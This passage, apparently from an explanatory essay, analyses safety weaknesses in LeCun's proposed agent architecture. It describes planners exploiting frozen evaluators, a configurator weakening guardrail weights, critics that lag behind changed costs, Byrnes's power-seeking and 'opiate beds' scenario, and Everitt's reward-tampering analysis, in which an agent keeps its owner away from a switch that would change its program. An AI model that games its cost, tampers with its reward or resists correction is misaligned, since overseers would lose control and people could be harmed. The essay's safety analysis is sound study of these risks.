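The cost could also read sensors directly. This suits force, temperature and battery charge, as long as the world model also predicts those readings. No sensor measures joy or pain in people, so a drive that depends on recognising them would need a trained classifier. The designers would then freeze the classifier, but an agent can still exploit a frozen classifier's mistakes, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments.

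LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that gradients of the cost can flow back through the world model and perception, for both planning and learning. This is harmless in planning, where only the proposed actions change, but in learning it could corrupt perception. Suppose perception represents the motor's heat as h = w × x, where x is 1 for a hot motor and w is 0.5, and the cost equals h. The gradient on w is 1, so a training step of size 0.1 lowers w to 0.4 and the cost from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the motor is just as hot as before.

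A stop-gradient would block this path, and DayDreamer keeps the actor's and critic's gradients from reaching its world model for a similar reason. LeCun's paper doesn't specify which gradients should train which modules, so his design allows this safeguard but doesn't include it.

The configurator could weaken a drive more directly. It sets the weights u, so it could reduce the weight on excessive force from 1 to 0.1 while the robot moves furniture. It also prepares perception to extract what the current task requires, which might leave out information that a guardrail depends on. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would choose subgoals. A design that relies on immutable drives would need limits on the module that sets their weights.

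Even with stable inputs and weights, the fixed cost depends on predictions. In the bound that Timor and colleagues proved, the fixed cost removes the reward term but leaves the dynamics term. Curiosity makes it harder to rely on predictions. LeCun told Manyika that a system uncertain about an action's result should take the action and learn from what happens. For those same actions, the predictions that a guardrail judges are least reliable. LeCun and Manyika don't discuss how to balance curiosity and guardrails.

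### What the critic would decide

In LeCun's design, the critic predicts long-term outcomes so that the agent can use its world model less. The agent would therefore rely heavily on the critic to evaluate outcomes beyond its planning horizon, as MuZero relies on its learned value. If a course of action would break a guardrail on its twentieth step but the planner looks only five steps ahead, the planner never applies the fixed cost to the violation. The agent avoids the violation only if the critic has learned to predict it.

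A permanent intrinsic cost removes one cause of outdated value estimates, since nobody replaces the reward, but the configurator can bring the problem back by changing the weights. Suppose a state leads to a heat cost of 0.2 and a hunger cost of 0.8, each with a weight of 1, and the critic has learned the total, 1.0. If the configurator triples the weight on hunger, the correct total is 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.6, but the critic still predicts 1.0.

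With a separate critic for each drive, the agent could multiply the two predictions by the new weights and get 2.6 at once, much as AlphaDev could change its weight on speed without retraining its two value outputs. Both predictions would still assume the old policy. LeCun's critic has several parts with separate weights, but the paper doesn't assign one part to each drive.

Planning at several levels could also reduce reliance on the critic. If each high-level step covers an hour, the fixed cost can evaluate ten hours of predictions in a ten-step plan. But higher levels keep less detail. A prediction that the robot will be at the airport in an hour may not include how close it came to pedestrians on the way, so the lower levels would have to check for that as the robot moved. This is hard to test for now, as V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead in its manipulation tests.

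The critic remains in LeCun's more recent plans. In the Brown slides, he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a model, and to use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment on rats suggests that a fixed evaluator can work with learned predictions. In 2013, the neuroscientists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported training rats with a metal lever that appeared shortly before an intensely salty solution entered their mouths. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached and gnawed it, although the salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them.

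Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, uses this result to distinguish two parts of the brain's motivation system. In his account, one part learns that the lever predicts salt, and another, largely innate, assigns a value to the predicted salt based on what the body needs now. That value can change immediately because the rat doesn't have to relearn what the lever means.

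A simple rule shows why a reward predictor would have trouble here. Let

reward = salt × (10 × need − 5)

where salt is 1 if the rat tastes it, and need runs from 0 for a well-supplied rat to 1 for a depleted one. The same taste is worth −5 at first and 5 after depletion. A program robot that predicts the taste and applies this rule would seek the lever at once. A reward head trained only on well-supplied rats would have seen −5 every time, with no evidence that need matters. It would have to taste the salt again while depleted, or somebody would have to relabel its stored experience using the new values, as in Plan2Explore.

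LeCun's agent could behave either way. If it planned far enough ahead to predict the taste, the intrinsic cost would give the right answer. But if it relied on the critic alone to evaluate the lever, the critic would output the costs it learned before depletion.

Rats have dedicated nerves for taste, so evolution could build a fixed response to a signal that means the same thing in every animal. A robot's battery gauge also gives a signal with a fixed meaning. Another person's distress is much more abstract to recognise, and the comparison is limited because this experiment doesn't show how the brain connects that distress to an innate drive.

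### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes accepts that an agent like the one LeCun proposes might one day be both capable and kind, but he objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun names some drives in a few sentences, without code or a detailed argument that they would make the agent controllable. Byrnes argues that following those suggestions would probably produce a capable agent that is indifferent to people's welfare and tries to escape their control.

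He starts with hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery is painful and the agent realises that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to take control of its power supply. If it is curious and people might leave it with nothing interesting to do, it has a reason to gain more freedom. Having more control helps satisfy both drives, even though neither is a drive for control. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that many different goals give an agent similar reasons to stay running, acquire resources and prevent others from changing its aims.

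A designer could leave out those three drives, but Byrnes argues that curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. People feel hunger and pain and still make good colleagues, but he argues that most people also care about others for their own sake, which an agent won't do unless its designers build that in.

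LeCun's social drives are supposed to do this, so Byrnes works out how a designer might implement them. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether they are happy, whether it is in their company, whether they are praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted combination of the ratings, with pain counting against the total. The designers then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

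In Byrnes's most vivid example, the robot straps people to beds and keeps them on opiates until they thank it for continuing. This scene is close to ideal by those questions, with happy people nearby, plenty of praise and no pain. Byrnes says something like this seems fairly likely, though not certain, and that the proposal gives no strong reason to rule it out.

He identifies two places where the design has to generalise beyond its training. The frozen network must score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic must predict the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Planning makes errors in either network worse, because a planner searches for low-cost plans and so tends to find the cases where the networks are wrong. A robot whose frozen network favours videos of happy people might discover that a certain texture makes a video score far higher, and then spend its time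 producing that texture, without any change to the network.

The game and robot experiments support parts of this argument. Policies learn behaviour that a frozen evaluator overrates, and TD-MPC2's value estimates were much too high for actions its planner rarely tried. The experiments don't test whether an agent would seek power, since none of the agents had a way to do so.

### Replies to the argument

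One reply is that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the latent state from perception, whereas Byrnes's example scores raw video. Byrnes agrees that this might make the first problem easier, because a good latent state leaves out irrelevant textures. But it could make labelling harder. If a person is physically comfortable but upset, the latent state may represent one of these facts more strongly than the other, and a human rater can't tell which from a list of numbers. He also asks how an immutable cost could keep working when training changes what the latent states mean.

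Another reply is that immutability is a matter of learning speed. A fixed module still changes, but very slowly, when engineers release a new version. Designers could also slow the world model's learning so that the critic, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of the agent could keep up. On this view, the highest levels of the world model might have to stay almost unchanged for about five years at a time.

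This reply correctly shifts attention from the cost module to how fast its inputs change relative to it. But slow changes can still add up. If a fixed cost depends on one direction in latent space and the relevant feature gradually rotates away from it, the cost keeps 87% of the signal after 30 degrees, half after 60 and none after 90. Slower change gives people more chances to notice the drift if they check for it, but it also limits how much the agent benefits from experience. DayDreamer's XArm recovered about five hours after sunrise changed the lighting because its networks could still learn.

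A related suggestion is to train separate networks to translate latent states into text, so that people can read what the agent predicts before it acts. An explicit plan makes this checking easier than a policy alone would, because the plan links each action to a predicted outcome and its cost. However, the translation could be wrong, and in Mode-1 the agent acts without a plan.

Others have proposed learning the social drives from large amounts of text and video, so that the network can predict how a typical person would feel in a situation. Byrnes answers that a model trained to predict the next frame of a video doesn't output feelings. Somebody still has to train it on labelled examples, and starting from a better network doesn't determine how it will score unlabelled situations.

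Every part of the 2022 paper is a sketch, including the world model, but Byrnes thinks the drives deserve different treatment. If research on them finishes last, people would know how to build a capable agent before they knew how to make it care about humans. He guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code to describe, which would make the problem finite, but nobody has written that code.

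### Would the agent change its own cost?

LeCun's rule against modification leaves open whether a capable agent would try to break it. In 2019, Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed this as *reward tampering*, in which an agent gets more reward by interfering with the process that produces it. They found that the incentive to tamper depends on which reward function the agent uses to judge its plans.

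Suppose cell 1 of the corridor contains a switch that rewrites the reward program to output a reward of 1 at every later step. The robot stands in cell 2. If it judges plans by the rewards it will actually receive, going to the switch is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 and driving to the charger is worth 0.81, so it goes to the switch. If it judges every plan by its current program, a detour to the switch lowers the value of reaching the charger from 0.81 to 0.9⁴, about 0.66, so it drives straight to the charger.

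An agent of the second kind might still resist correction. If it expects its later self to follow whichever program is installed, it expects never to reach the charger once someone flips the switch. Its current program assigns that future a value of 0, so the agent has a reason to keep everyone, including its owner, away from the switch. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if it would always follow its current program. That agent has no reason to protect or alter the program, though it may plan badly when a change is coming.

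All this assumes that the agent can apply its current reward function to imagined futures. PETS can do this in its simulated tasks, and LeCun's planner could do it with the intrinsic cost. MuZero and Dreamer have only a predictor trained on past rewards. If a robot with such a predictor bumped into the switch by accident, its memory would fill with rewards of 1, and the predictor would learn to predict them. The robot would then seek out the switch, even though it judged every plan by its current predictor. LeCun's critic has the same weakness, because it learns from stored costs.

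The argument also applies only to the cost function itself. A robot with a fixed dislike of heat could still cover its heat sensor. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the inputs as a separate problem, and one of their remedies is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. LeCun's cost module does take an estimated state as input, but this helps only if the estimate still represents the motor as hot after the sensor is covered.

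### From games to larger agents

Nobody has published results from an agent with LeCun's complete architecture, so anyone judging it has to extrapolate from experiments with games, simulated bodies and tabletop robots.

Several of the mechanisms should carry over. Discounting leaves distant outcomes to the critic, whatever the network's size. A larger agent that compares more plans has more chances to find one that its cost or critic misjudges, as happened when very large searches lowered MuZero's scores in two Atari games. The judges in the drawer experiments were trained to score robot videos in general, which is close to what a social drive would need, but training against them still increased the wrong behaviour.

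Other findings may be specific to small agents, since larger networks and better encoders often predict more accurately. TD-MPC2 improved greatly as it grew, and a model with broad knowledge of kitchens might not confuse two drawers. MuZero's narrow latent states are weak evidence against LeCun's design, because MuZero learns only from reward, value and policy errors, while LeCun's world model would learn by predicting abstract representations of future states. DreamerV2 and V-JEPA 2-AC are closer comparisons, and both suggest that a useful world model doesn't need reward in its weights.

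The experiments could also understate the difficulty because in a game, a program returns the true score. The agent can use it to correct its predictions, and researchers can use it to measure how wrong they were. Since no program returns the true amount of distress in a room, an agent with a mistaken social drive would get the same mistaken signal from new experience, and its developers would have no exact score to compare it with.

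The agents in these experiments also had very few ways to interfere with their objectives. MuZero couldn't edit the program that scores Breakout, and V-JEPA 2-AC couldn't influence which goal photograph it was given. The fact that they didn't interfere is therefore almost no evidence of how an agent that could do such things would behave, and their failures don't show that such an agent would try.
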